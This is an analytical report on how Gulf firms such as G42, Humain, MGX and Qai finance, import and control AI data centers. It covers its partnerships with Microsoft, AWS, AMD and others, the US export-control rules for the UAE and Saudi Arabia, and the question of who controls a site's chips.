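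Microsoft and G42 announced a 200-megawatt data center expansion that Khazna is to deliver, with the first capacity due before the end of 2026, according to Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE's digital future with major data centre expansion*. Building 200 megawatts of capacity and filling it with Nvidia's current systems would cost about $7.6 billion, based on Epoch's estimate for Stargate UAE. Microsoft has budgeted a little over $5.5 billion for all its capital spending in the country from 2026 to 2029. The difference is roughly what the buildings would cost, which suggests that Khazna pays for the buildings and Microsoft for the machines. But the budget would also be enough if Microsoft filled part of the space with ordinary cloud servers, so the figures do not confirm this split.

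This expansion and the first phase of Stargate UAE appear to be separate projects with different users, though both are for 200 megawatts, involve Khazna, and had a target of late 2026.

Microsoft holds its own export licenses and runs its own chips. It uses them to offer its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others to customers in the UAE, including public bodies, which it serves together with G42. In September 2025, the Commerce Department licensed Microsoft to ship GB300s equivalent to 60,400 A100s, the 2020 Nvidia model in which Microsoft states its chip counts. A GB300 is about eight times as fast as an A100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so the license covered about 7,500 GB300s, a fifth of the 35,000 chips Washington approved for G42 two months later. Microsoft's GB300s would need about 16 megawatts.

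Microsoft's partnership with G42 is among the firmest in the Gulf. Microsoft says it had invested $1.5 billion by the end of 2025. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Despite its name, the agreement is a binding contract between the two companies. It requires both to meet or exceed American standards in areas such as cybersecurity, export controls and customer identity checks. Microsoft keeps the chips, so G42 gains capital, rent and access to services but no additional chips of its own.

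### Building jointly with a cloud provider

Humain and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, plan to share the work more evenly. In May 2025 they announced plans to jointly invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone" in Saudi Arabia, according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone to accelerate AI adoption*. The zone would have AWS servers, fast networks for training and inference, and AWS software for developing AI. The joint figure does not show how much each company would contribute.

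In the next announcement, Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025), AWS and Humain planned to "provide, deploy and manage" up to 150,000 AI chips at a site in Riyadh. This wording does not specify which company would buy the chips or which would run them. AWS also became Humain's "preferred AI partner", which does not by itself oblige Humain to buy anything.

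By September 2026 the companies had committed to make up to 50 megawatts available by 2028, with both Nvidia and Trainium chips (Rijo, 2026, *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028*). That is too little power for the 150,000 chips in the earlier commitment, though Rijo treats the two commitments as the same. It would supply 333 watts per chip, about a sixth of what a Blackwell needs. Trainium chips use less than Blackwells, but still more than 333 watts once the rest of the system is included. If all the chips were Blackwells, 50 megawatts would run about 24,000 of them. Either the companies have scaled the plan down or the 50 megawatts are a first stage.

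The $5.3 billion in the headline is for Amazon's Saudi cloud region, a group of data centers for general cloud services. Amazon announced it in March 2024, more than a year before Humain existed. The region will have three separate zones, each able to keep running if another fails, according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026), a Russian trade report. It is due to open in December 2026. Journalists easily confuse the region with the AI Zone because the two have similar budgets and the same cloud provider, but the cloud region would go ahead without Humain.

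Customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad will use the AI Zone by buying computing from AWS and Humain. How much Humain benefits depends largely on which company signs those contracts. If customers buy through AWS, Humain could be little more than a landlord with a share of the revenue. If Humain owns some of the chips and sells their use itself, the zone adds to its own cloud business. Both companies can agree to a joint announcement without settling this question, and the published figures do not show that they have settled it.

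### Signing an anchor tenant

Humain's other route is to find an anchor tenant before it builds, meaning a large customer whose long lease makes it possible to finance the data center. The tenant may rent powered space for its own chips or sign a capacity lease, which gives it the use of a fixed amount of the site's compute for a set number of years. In both cases, a bank lends to the developer against the expected rent.

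A simplified example shows why the size of the lease matters. Suppose a 100-megawatt building without chips costs $1 billion, and the developer borrows $700 million of that for 15 years at 7% interest. The yearly payment is

700 × 0.07 / (1 − 1.07⁻¹⁵) ≈ $77 million.

In an invented example with realistic figures, tenants pay $150 a month for each kilowatt, and a full building brings in $180 million a year. After $20 million in running costs, the developer has $160 million, about twice what it owes the bank each year. If tenants take only half the space and running costs stay the same, the developer has $70 million left and can't cover the loan payments. A state-backed developer can build despite this risk because its owner can make up the shortfall, which is one reason Gulf firms sometimes announce sites before they have tenants.

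Humain's largest prospective tenant is xAI, now SpaceXAI. In November 2025 the two companies announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia and plans to offer xAI's Grok model across the kingdom. At Epoch's cost per megawatt, the data center would cost about $19 billion including chips. Humain later invested in xAI, so it is partly funding its own tenant. A bank would have more confidence in a tenant funded by others, though such an investment can be sensible. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models to businesses, is to take at least 50 megawatts.

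Two further deals became public on October 22, 2026, and both involve a customer taking 50 megawatts. Humain planned up to 84 megawatts of new Nvidia systems, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) put the total at about 27,000 GPUs, starting with Blackwell Ultra chips (the GB300's generation) in the last quarter of 2026 and then Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027. If the GPUs are spread evenly across the 84 megawatts, the American customer gets about 16,000 and Humain has about 11,000 left to use or rent out.

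Humain disclosed neither the customer's name nor the contract's value, so outsiders can't tell whether the customer is a company with large profits or a startup that depends on its next funding round. The customer could also be a tenant Humain has already announced, in which case adding the 50 megawatts to xAI's 500 would count some demand twice.

The other deal is with Nebius, a cloud provider based in the Netherlands. Nebius is to take up to 50 megawatts at a campus in Oxagon, an industrial city in Neom, Saudi Arabia's huge development on the Red Sea. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reported that the campus is planned to total 360 megawatts and open in phases from the last quarter of 2027. Humain's partner there is DataVolt, a Saudi data center developer, so those two companies decide between them who owns the building.

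Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* describes a "preliminary framework agreement" for half of the first 100 megawatts. The agreement covers data center capacity, so Nebius may well bring its own chips, as cloud providers often do. If it does, the Oxagon deal would add no chips to Humain's stock, while the Nvidia expansion would add up to 27,000. Nebius also rents computing to other companies, including Microsoft and Meta, so the eventual user of a chip in Oxagon could be a Nebius customer, with two contracts between it and Humain.

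Humain still has to pay for construction before it collects any rent. In January 2026 it announced a non-binding framework for up to $1.2 billion in financing from Infra, the Saudi government's National Infrastructure Fund. By November the two had signed deals for a little over half that amount, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The signed deals would pay for about 18 megawatts of data centers with chips, or perhaps 45 to 65 megawatts of buildings without them. Financing from a state fund to a state-owned company can speed up construction, but it is weaker evidence of commercial demand than a loan from a private bank would be.

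### Forming a venture with chip suppliers

In November 2025 Humain agreed to form a joint venture with AMD and Cisco, two of its suppliers, to build up to 1 gigawatt of AI infrastructure by 2030. AMD would supply GPUs and Cisco networking equipment, and both would hold minority stakes. The first phase was a 100-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia, with Luma AI, an American developer of video models, as its customer. The venture would own the infrastructure, so Humain would own the chips indirectly, through its shares.

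A supplier has good reason to invest in its own customer. If AMD earns 50 cents of gross profit on each dollar of chips, it recovers a $100 million stake once the venture has bought $200 million worth. AMD also gains a large site where developers adapt their software to its chips, an important benefit because most AI software runs best on Nvidia's. Humain gets partners who lose money if the project fails, and possibly better terms or earlier delivery. But the venture will find it hard to switch to another supplier.

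The venture's 1 gigawatt probably includes some of the AMD equipment Humain had already planned, so adding the two figures would count that equipment twice. Patel and colleagues reported that in May 2025 Humain planned to deploy up to 500 megawatts of AMD equipment for about $10 billion over five years, and another 500 megawatts of Nvidia systems. The AMD plan comes to $20 million per megawatt, about half of Epoch's estimate for a complete Nvidia site, so the $10 billion may exclude the buildings or some of the machines.

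In August 2026, Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, reported a further expansion of the work with these suppliers during LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. It matters how much money AMD and Cisco have paid in, because a small stake gives a supplier most of the publicity and sales at little risk. It also matters whether Luma's contract requires it to pay for all 100 megawatts. Humain has invested in Luma as well, so part of the customer's money comes from its landlord, which is the same weakness as in the xAI deal.

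### Buying and renting capacity abroad

A state-backed firm can also buy data centers where the chips already are. Using chips in the United States requires no export license, and American sites are out of range of Iranian missiles. The largest such purchase is Aligned Data Centers, a Texas company with about 50 campuses in the United States and Latin America. In October 2025, a group of investors agreed to buy it from funds run by the Australian firm Macquarie, valuing it at about $40 billion including debt. The buyers were MGX, BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners, and the AI Infrastructure Partnership, an investment group whose members include Microsoft, Nvidia and MGX itself.

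Aligned had more than 5 gigawatts of operating and planned capacity, as much as the whole campus planned for Abu Dhabi. The price works out to about $8 million per megawatt, far too little to include the chips. Aligned rents buildings with power and cooling to cloud companies and other large customers, who install their own machines. MGX would therefore get a share of the rent and some say in where Aligned builds next, but no computing time. The parties signed a binding purchase contract and expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2026. Whether the campuses can be counted as MGX's depends on whether the deal was completed and on MGX's percentage, since "a group including MGX" could mean that MGX holds half of the equity or a tenth.

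G42 also rents data center space abroad. Its cloud subsidiary, Core42, had a 10-megawatt data center in Fort Worth, Texas, and 70 megawatts in upstate New York in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, who expected the New York site to pass 200 megawatts in 2026. TeraWulf, a publicly traded American company, built the New York campus and leases space there to Core42, which runs the machines and sells the computing. At Stargate UAE, these roles are reversed. The combined 80 megawatts is small compared with the Aligned purchase, but G42 has a more direct claim on the compute. Outsiders can also check the New York lease in TeraWulf's stock market filings, while they have no such way to check Khazna's.

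Humain also announced plans in November 2025 to acquire up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years for sites in Saudi Arabia and the United States. The 27,000 GPUs in its October 2026 expansion are less than 5% of that number. DataVolt, Humain's partner at Oxagon, promised in May 2025 to invest $20 billion in American data centers. These plans also served a diplomatic purpose, since the Trump administration wanted Gulf investment in the United States alongside chip sales to the Gulf. They are weaker evidence than the Core42 lease until Humain and DataVolt name sites and sign power contracts.

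In December 2025, within days of Qai's launch, Qai and Brookfield announced a joint venture with a planned size of $20 billion for projects in Qatar and abroad. Qatar contributes capital, local power and land, and Brookfield contributes capital from its own investors and long experience with power plants and data centers. At Epoch's cost for Stargate UAE, $20 billion would pay for about 530 megawatts of data centers with chips. Without chips, it would pay for well over a gigawatt of buildings. Qai's compute would depend heavily on which of these the partners intend. The project on the Drax estate in England suggests that they are looking first for sites with power, and a power station's grid connection is valuable whoever supplies the chips.

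### What to ask about a new deal

The table sets out who does what in each kind of deal. "Unclear" means that the public terms do not settle the point.

| Kind of deal | Who pays | Who owns the building | Who owns the chips | Who runs them | Who gets the compute | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus for American companies (Stargate UAE) | G42 for the buildings, chips unclear | G42, through Khazna | Probably G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | Mainly OpenAI | First 200 MW in commissioning, later sites under review |
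| Investment from a cloud provider (Microsoft and G42) | Microsoft, probably with Khazna | Microsoft or Khazna | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft's customers | Microsoft has its shares, 200 MW expansion under way |
| Joint building (AWS and Humain) | Both, split unclear | Unclear | Unclear | AWS and Humain | Customers of both | Up to 50 MW by 2028, after a plan for 150,000 chips |
| Anchor tenant (Humain with xAI, Nebius and others) | Humain, its partners and lenders | Humain or a partner | Humain or the tenant | Varies | The tenant | Nebius agreement preliminary, one American customer unnamed |
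| Venture with suppliers (Humain, AMD and Cisco) | The three partners | The venture | The venture | Unclear | Luma AI in the first phase | Expansion reported in August |
| Purchase abroad (MGX and Aligned) | MGX and other investors | Aligned | Aligned's tenants | Aligned's tenants | Aligned's tenants and their customers | Binding contract, closing planned for the first half of 2026 |

For a new deal, these questions usually reveal more than the headline figure:

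- How many megawatts must the customer pay for even if it leaves them idle, and for how many years?
- Who places the order for the chips, and who keeps them when the lease ends?
- Do the megawatts or dollars include any from an earlier announcement?
- Has the state-backed firm, or a fund with the same owner, invested in its own customer?
- Which conditions can still cancel the deal, such as a missing export license, a failed loan or an attack on the site?
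- Does any party have to publish accounts in which the obligation would appear?

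## Getting permission to import the chips

Even with a signed partnership, G42 and Humain need a US export license or an exemption for each shipment of American AI chips. The US government has changed the rules several times since January 2025, and as of December 2026 they depend mainly on the destination country. G42 can import as many chips into the UAE as it can buy, at least until April 2027, while Humain still needs a license for any it brings into Saudi Arabia.

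### Why Washington can decide

BIS controls goods according to what they can do and where they are going. The most powerful AI chips fall under entry 3A090.a of its regulations. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the main threshold as a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and Amazon's Trainium2 about 10,400, so Amazon, like Nvidia, needs permission to send its own chips to Riyadh. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also covered if its performance per square millimeter is high enough, because a buyer could otherwise get around the limit by linking many small chips.

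Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan and may never pass through the United States. The US government still claims authority over them through its foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, such as design software or chipmaking tools. Nearly every advanced chip factory outside China uses such technology, so a Gulf firm can't avoid the controls by ordering from a European or Korean designer. The rule for AI chips now applies to every destination, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

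The destination determines whether the seller needs a license. BIS sorts countries into groups, including A:5 for close allies, D:4 for countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS first restricted AI chips for China in October 2022, and a year later it extended the license requirement to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain among the countries affected. These states and the UAE came under the chip controls because they were in D:4, the missile technology group.

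### From the Diffusion Rule to the first licenses

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend the controls worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license for top chips everywhere and also controlled the weights (the trained internal numbers) of the most advanced closed models. Close allies got broad exemptions. Most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, got a default allowance of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, with more for companies that met security conditions.

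Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, on the eve of President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it. But BIS kept enforcing the older license requirement for the D groups, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The UAE and Saudi Arabia no longer faced the cap but still needed licenses.

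During the same visit, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for technology cooperation, with the reported quota of 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could house 2.5 million AI processors, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), so the quota would fill it in five years. However, the chips still needed export licenses, and few were shipped for months.

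The first licenses went to American operators, including Microsoft's in September 2025. G42 had reportedly been left out of the early approvals when it told a reporter that it could safely house and own the most advanced chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Ownership was the obstacle, since an American company could get permission to run Nvidia's chips in a building G42 owned, but G42 could not yet get permission to buy them.

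That changed in November 2025, when the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis in an American law and policy journal, reports that the approvals carried "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and came only after the department had pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. G42's allowance was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it had sought, and Humain's was about 6% of the 600,000 it had said it would acquire over three years.

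Deliveries were even slower. Humain received some Blackwells in December 2025, but by July 2026 only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42. Officials were still discussing G42's security that spring. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes the State Department's promise of continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". The department also acknowledged G42's progress on the Regulated Technology Environment, its system for guarding American chips.

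### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department stopped requiring licenses to export AI chips to a short list of recipients in the UAE. BIS's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* moved the country from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which includes longstanding NATO allies. Membership in A:5 would normally end the license requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept it for the UAE and exempted only the recipients named in a new three-part annex, Supplement No. 8.

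The first part of the annex covers government agencies, expressly including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. It excludes state-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors and grantees. The second part covers two Emirati firms, G42 (with its subsidiary G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42. The third covers Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with all their subsidiaries. G42's entry has no clause covering all its subsidiaries, so a G42 company that the annex doesn't name can't safely assume that it is exempt.

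The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user of the chips are on the list. Core42 can import a server for its own data center, but not one that it will hand over to an unlisted Emirati bank. It can probably still rent computing time to the bank, because BIS has generally not treated remote access as an export. The list therefore restricts who may hold the chips much more than who may use them, and an excluded state-owned corporation could still become a large customer of G42.

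The rule sets no maximum number of chips for the listed buyers, so the reported quota of 500,000 a year has no force for them under the rule. The rule also doesn't repeat the security conditions attached to the November 2025 licenses. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) predicts that the compliance systems Emirati firms built for those licenses will shape what American officials expect of others in the region. Such expectations are weaker than license conditions, because breaking a condition is itself a violation.

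Government agencies and the American companies, but not G42 and Core42, also gained a wider exemption, called Strategic Trade Authorization, for goods such as military equipment, satellite parts and the thermal cameras used to guard data centers. Morgan Lewis thinks that, as a result, the UAE government may no longer have to notify Washington before making certain investments in American companies with sensitive technology, though the two firms still would.

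Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license or a place on the list. When a company applies for a place, the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Defense and Energy departments in this process, although ordinary license applications also go to them.

BIS "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for chips and servers in the UAE. That statement appears in the rule's introduction, not in the regulation itself, so MGX's transactions still need individual approval, as Morgan Lewis points out. This may matter little to MGX in practice, since an investor seldom needs to import chips itself.

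### What "become US companies" means

The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, which is 270 days after the rule took effect. To keep it, the two firms must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again under the 30-day procedure. The approvals for Emirati government agencies and the American companies have no end date.

BIS did not define the phrase, as Morgan Lewis notes. Under the least demanding reading, a firm could comply by registering a parent company in Delaware without changing its shareholders. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) takes the phrase to mean that the firms must have their headquarters in the United States. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which is more than either reading requires. A majority sale would reduce Sheikh Tahnoon's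 formal power over the company, but registering a new parent might not.

G42 had made little progress by September 2026, when The Next Web relayed a Bloomberg report that its executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to create a new company in the United States. Selling control of a private firm of this size usually takes many months because buyers have to examine its accounts and agree on a price, and this sale would also need Abu Dhabi's consent. G42 therefore seems more likely to meet the deadline by creating a new holding company than by completing a sale. It could also reapply, and BIS can extend the exemption by publishing a notice.

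Missing the deadline would do limited damage. G42 would lose the right to receive new chips without a license, but the rule does not require it to give up chips it already has, which gives it a strong reason to import early. OpenAI and Oracle could still import chips for Stargate UAE under their own names. The main effect would be on who owns the machines added to the campus later, with G42 again hosting other companies' chips, as it was in October 2025.

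### Chinese customers and the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy Blackwell chips could usually rent them in other countries. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. From May 2025, a seller could need a license if it knew that a model trained for a Chinese company would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but ordinary commercial rental was still allowed.

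BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, closes much of this route. A seller now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a group D:5 country. Export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. The rule applies to data centers anywhere in the world, although a summary published with Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as covering data centers in arms-embargoed countries.

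"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or about 300 GB200s, which would use less than a megawatt. The first phase of Stargate UAE will have more than 300 times as much. A Gulf cloud provider could therefore serve many small Chinese customers only until their combined use reached the threshold, which is a fraction of one building's capacity.

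The restriction also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive, and the owner or operator must then get the license. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". G42's July exemption does not exempt it from this requirement, because the new control restricts end use, and BIS stated in the UAE rule that being on the list does not override such restrictions.

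Some gaps remain. BIS will review applications case by case, so it can still approve Chinese customers. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers and social media users see and can run on the same chips as other AI. The limit applies to one data center or to several that are linked, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten separate sites, though the chips would be hard to use together for one training run. The operator must also find out who ultimately owns its customers. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and may still change the threshold.

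The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the sellers file reports. This gives G42 a further reason to acquire a parent headquartered in the United States, since it could then presumably use the exemption to expand into all five countries. The list of approved buyers in Supplement No. 8 covers only the UAE.

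BIS also formally removed the Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on model weights, eighteen months after announcing that it would. OpenAI therefore needs no model-weight license to install its models in Abu Dhabi. The removal may also have lifted a restriction on unlisted Emirati buyers. In July BIS had relied on the rule's worldwide requirement to keep top chips from them, so whether they are still restricted depends on the wording that replaced it. BIS probably did not intend to lift the restriction, and a careful exporter would check before shipping.

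### What Saudi Arabia still needs

Saudi Arabia remains under the older system. It was among the countries that needed licenses in 2023, and the November 2026 rule restored that requirement when it removed the Diffusion Rule. There is no list of approved Saudi buyers, so Humain must get a license for any chips beyond the 35,000 it may already buy. The U.S. government can set a quantity, attach conditions or leave an application pending.

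American companies also need licenses to bring chips into Saudi Arabia. xAI can bring any number of chips into the UAE, but its 500-megawatt Saudi project with Humain would need permission for roughly 240,000 Blackwells, about seven times Humain's 2025 allowance. AWS and Humain's plan for up to 150,000 chips in Riyadh would also exceed that allowance. The 27,000 GPUs in Humain's October 2026 expansion with Nvidia would fit within it if Humain has not used much of it and the license covers the newer Vera Rubin systems.

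| Importer | Into the UAE | Into Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| The country's own government agencies | No license | License |
| G42 and Core42 | No license until April 6, 2027 | License |
| The eight listed American companies | No license | License |
| MGX | License, with favorable review promised | License |
| Humain | License | License, up to 35,000 GB300s approved in 2025 |
| State-owned corporations and other firms | License, or a place on the list | License |

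The exemptions in the table do not cover data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

Saudi Arabia may get better terms. Just Security doubts that Washington can keep favoring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel, and Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for other Gulf partners. But the November 2026 agreement with Qatar keeps both a ceiling and security conditions. A Saudi arrangement could follow either model, and the difference is large for Humain, which wants far more than 35,000 chips.

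### The dispute over the government's reasons

BIS gave mainly military and commercial reasons for the UAE rule. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. It also described the UAE as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and the source of more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. Cooperation has continued since. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the two militaries set up a joint AI task force in Abu Dhabi the same month.

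Just Security mainly objects that it is unclear what the United States got in return. It finds no new Emirati security commitments in the July decision and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. The one clear exception is the promise to make G42 American, though G42 might fulfill it just by changing its registration. The U.S. government can reasonably reply that a partner under missile attack needs some reward for taking America's side, and that chip sales bring revenue to American companies. But rewarding past help leaves Washington with less to offer next time, whereas licensing each batch of chips would have let it ask for something in return every time.

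Diversion to China is the more concrete worry. Fortune (2023) reported that G42 once bought servers and other data center equipment from Huawei and promised in 2023 to phase out such purchases. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) refers to G42's alleged history of transferring technology to China and says the head of BIS has called the bureau's enforcement staff too small. BIS answers that the UAE has become a regional leader in controlling strategic goods and that an American export control officer works there, but one officer is thin coverage for a country that BIS calls a global logistics hub.

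Just Security also warned in July that Chinese companies could now use the UAE's data centers remotely, because the limits on this had been conditions of licenses that G42 no longer needed. The critics were right about the gap, and the November rule has since closed most of it. In its press release, BIS (2026) explained the rule much as the critics had explained the danger, stating that companies must not use data centers in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. It credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

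The remaining problem is how BIS would learn of a violation. From a license application, officials learn in advance who wants the chips, how many, and for what purpose, and they can attach conditions. BIS expects the UAE rule to reduce applications by about 50 a year and values the saved paperwork at $950. Customs filings will still record shipments, but nobody has to explain a purchase beforehand. Critics of the Gulf sales should also acknowledge that Washington has relaxed its policy toward China itself. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licenses for certain chips bound for China and began judging those applications case by case.

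The last objection concerns the president's family. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* reports that, four days before the January 2025 inauguration, investors linked to the UAE paid half a billion dollars for almost half of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, backed the investment. The report counts at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE. The family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy, also helped found the company, according to Just Security. World Liberty has denied that the deal had anything to do with decisions on chips.

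The investment is a serious conflict of interest, but the timing does not prove that it bought the approvals. The Senate report comes from the president's political opponents, and the war with Iran could also explain the July rule. The November 2025 decision allowed 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain, so it did not single out the UAE. The July rule did, but outsiders cannot tell how much the investment and the war each influenced it. According to Just Security, the decision may not survive a change of leadership in Washington. BIS used a legal exemption for export controls to issue the July rule without first asking for public comment, and a later administration could withdraw it the same way.

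## Working out who controls a data center

An export license determines which company may receive a chip. How the chip is used after that depends on who holds the building, the passwords and the contracts, which may be three different companies. Owning the chips doesn't guarantee control of them, because a firm that has rented out its chips on a five-year lease can't run its own models on them without breaking the lease.

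Effective control of a data center has two parts, directing its chips and stopping them. Directing them is much harder, because a company needs working machines, passwords and trained staff, whereas an electricity supplier can stop them by cutting the power. Several parties to a deal can usually stop a data center, but only one or two can choose what it computes.

### Six powers to look for

The owner of a data center site holds the land, the building and usually the power and cooling equipment. The owner normally maintains that equipment and collects rent, but in a dispute it can refuse entry, stop repairs or evict a tenant that has broken the lease. The land register, the lease and the lender's mortgage show who the owner is. Gulf land registers are mostly closed to the public, so outsiders often have to infer the owner from construction contracts and loan announcements.

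The owner of the chips can sell them, borrow against them or take them back when a lease ends, but has little power over them during the lease. In a dispute with the operator, the owner can ask a court to order the chips' return, but can't use them while somebody else has the passwords, and may need US government permission to move them to another country. Purchase orders and customs records show who bought the chips. Loan filings also help identify the owner, because lenders often take GPUs as collateral.

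Whoever holds the operating software and access keys directs the machines from day to day. Each server contains a small management computer that can switch the server off or reinstall its software, even when the main system has crashed. A scheduling program assigns jobs to the chips, and an identity system checks who may log in. A company with the administrator passwords for all three decides what runs, and in a dispute it can lock everyone else out within minutes, even from another continent. The operating agreement should name this company. It also helps to ask who employs the administrators and where they keep the master passwords.

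Encryption keys give their holder narrower control. S&P Global considers them crucial to legal and operational control, because nobody can read encrypted data without them. But they don't protect the customer's computing time, since the operator can still switch the servers off.

American cloud providers sell several versions of this split. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) sorts them by who runs the system. In the simplest version, the American company runs everything and the customer may keep its own encryption keys. In another, a local company runs the cloud with American technology. For example, S3NS, which is majority-owned by the French firm Thales, runs its cloud with Google's technology. The most independent version is a disconnected system on the customer's premises, managed by local staff with security clearances. Meinhardt and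 colleagues question whether even these systems are truly cut off from their suppliers. They also point out that Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, which implies that they could receive such an order.

The right to computing time usually comes from a capacity lease. The customer normally chooses what to run, within the operator's rules. If the operator cuts off access, the customer can sue, but a court is more likely to award money than to order access restored. The most relevant clauses cover suspension, priority when capacity is short, and "step-in rights", which let a lender or landlord take over operations after a default. A developer has less control over the compute when it sells its model through another company's cloud. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI notes that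 a developer may be unable to move this kind of compute to research.

Replacement chips, spare parts and software updates come mainly from Nvidia, under conditions that Washington sets. Control over these supplies determines how fast a site can grow and how long it keeps working. It has little effect in a sudden dispute, because installed chips keep running without new deliveries, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its GPUs contain no kill switch. Export licenses and the list of approved recipients in the UAE show who may receive supplies. Exporters hold further records, because even sales to listed buyers call for checks on end users and end uses, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).

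Governments hold the remaining power, which is to compel the other parties by law. A state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad. Its regulators routinely inspect sites and request records, and in a dispute it can order a company to hand over data, drop a customer or close a building. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American cloud providers wherever they store it, but it does not let them take over the chips. To cut off a customer, the US government would use sanctions or export controls. A company's place of registration, its ultimate parent and the location of its staff show which governments can compel it.

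These legal powers can conflict. In July 2025, Microsoft, an American company, cut off services to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued in a Delhi court, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

### How often the operator is American

It is easier to find out a data center operator's nationality than who holds its passwords. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) recorded the nationality of operators of data centers outside the United States to estimate how many of these data centers foreign governments could reach through their own companies. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They searched by hand where Perplexity found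 nothing clear, and reviewed every entry. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

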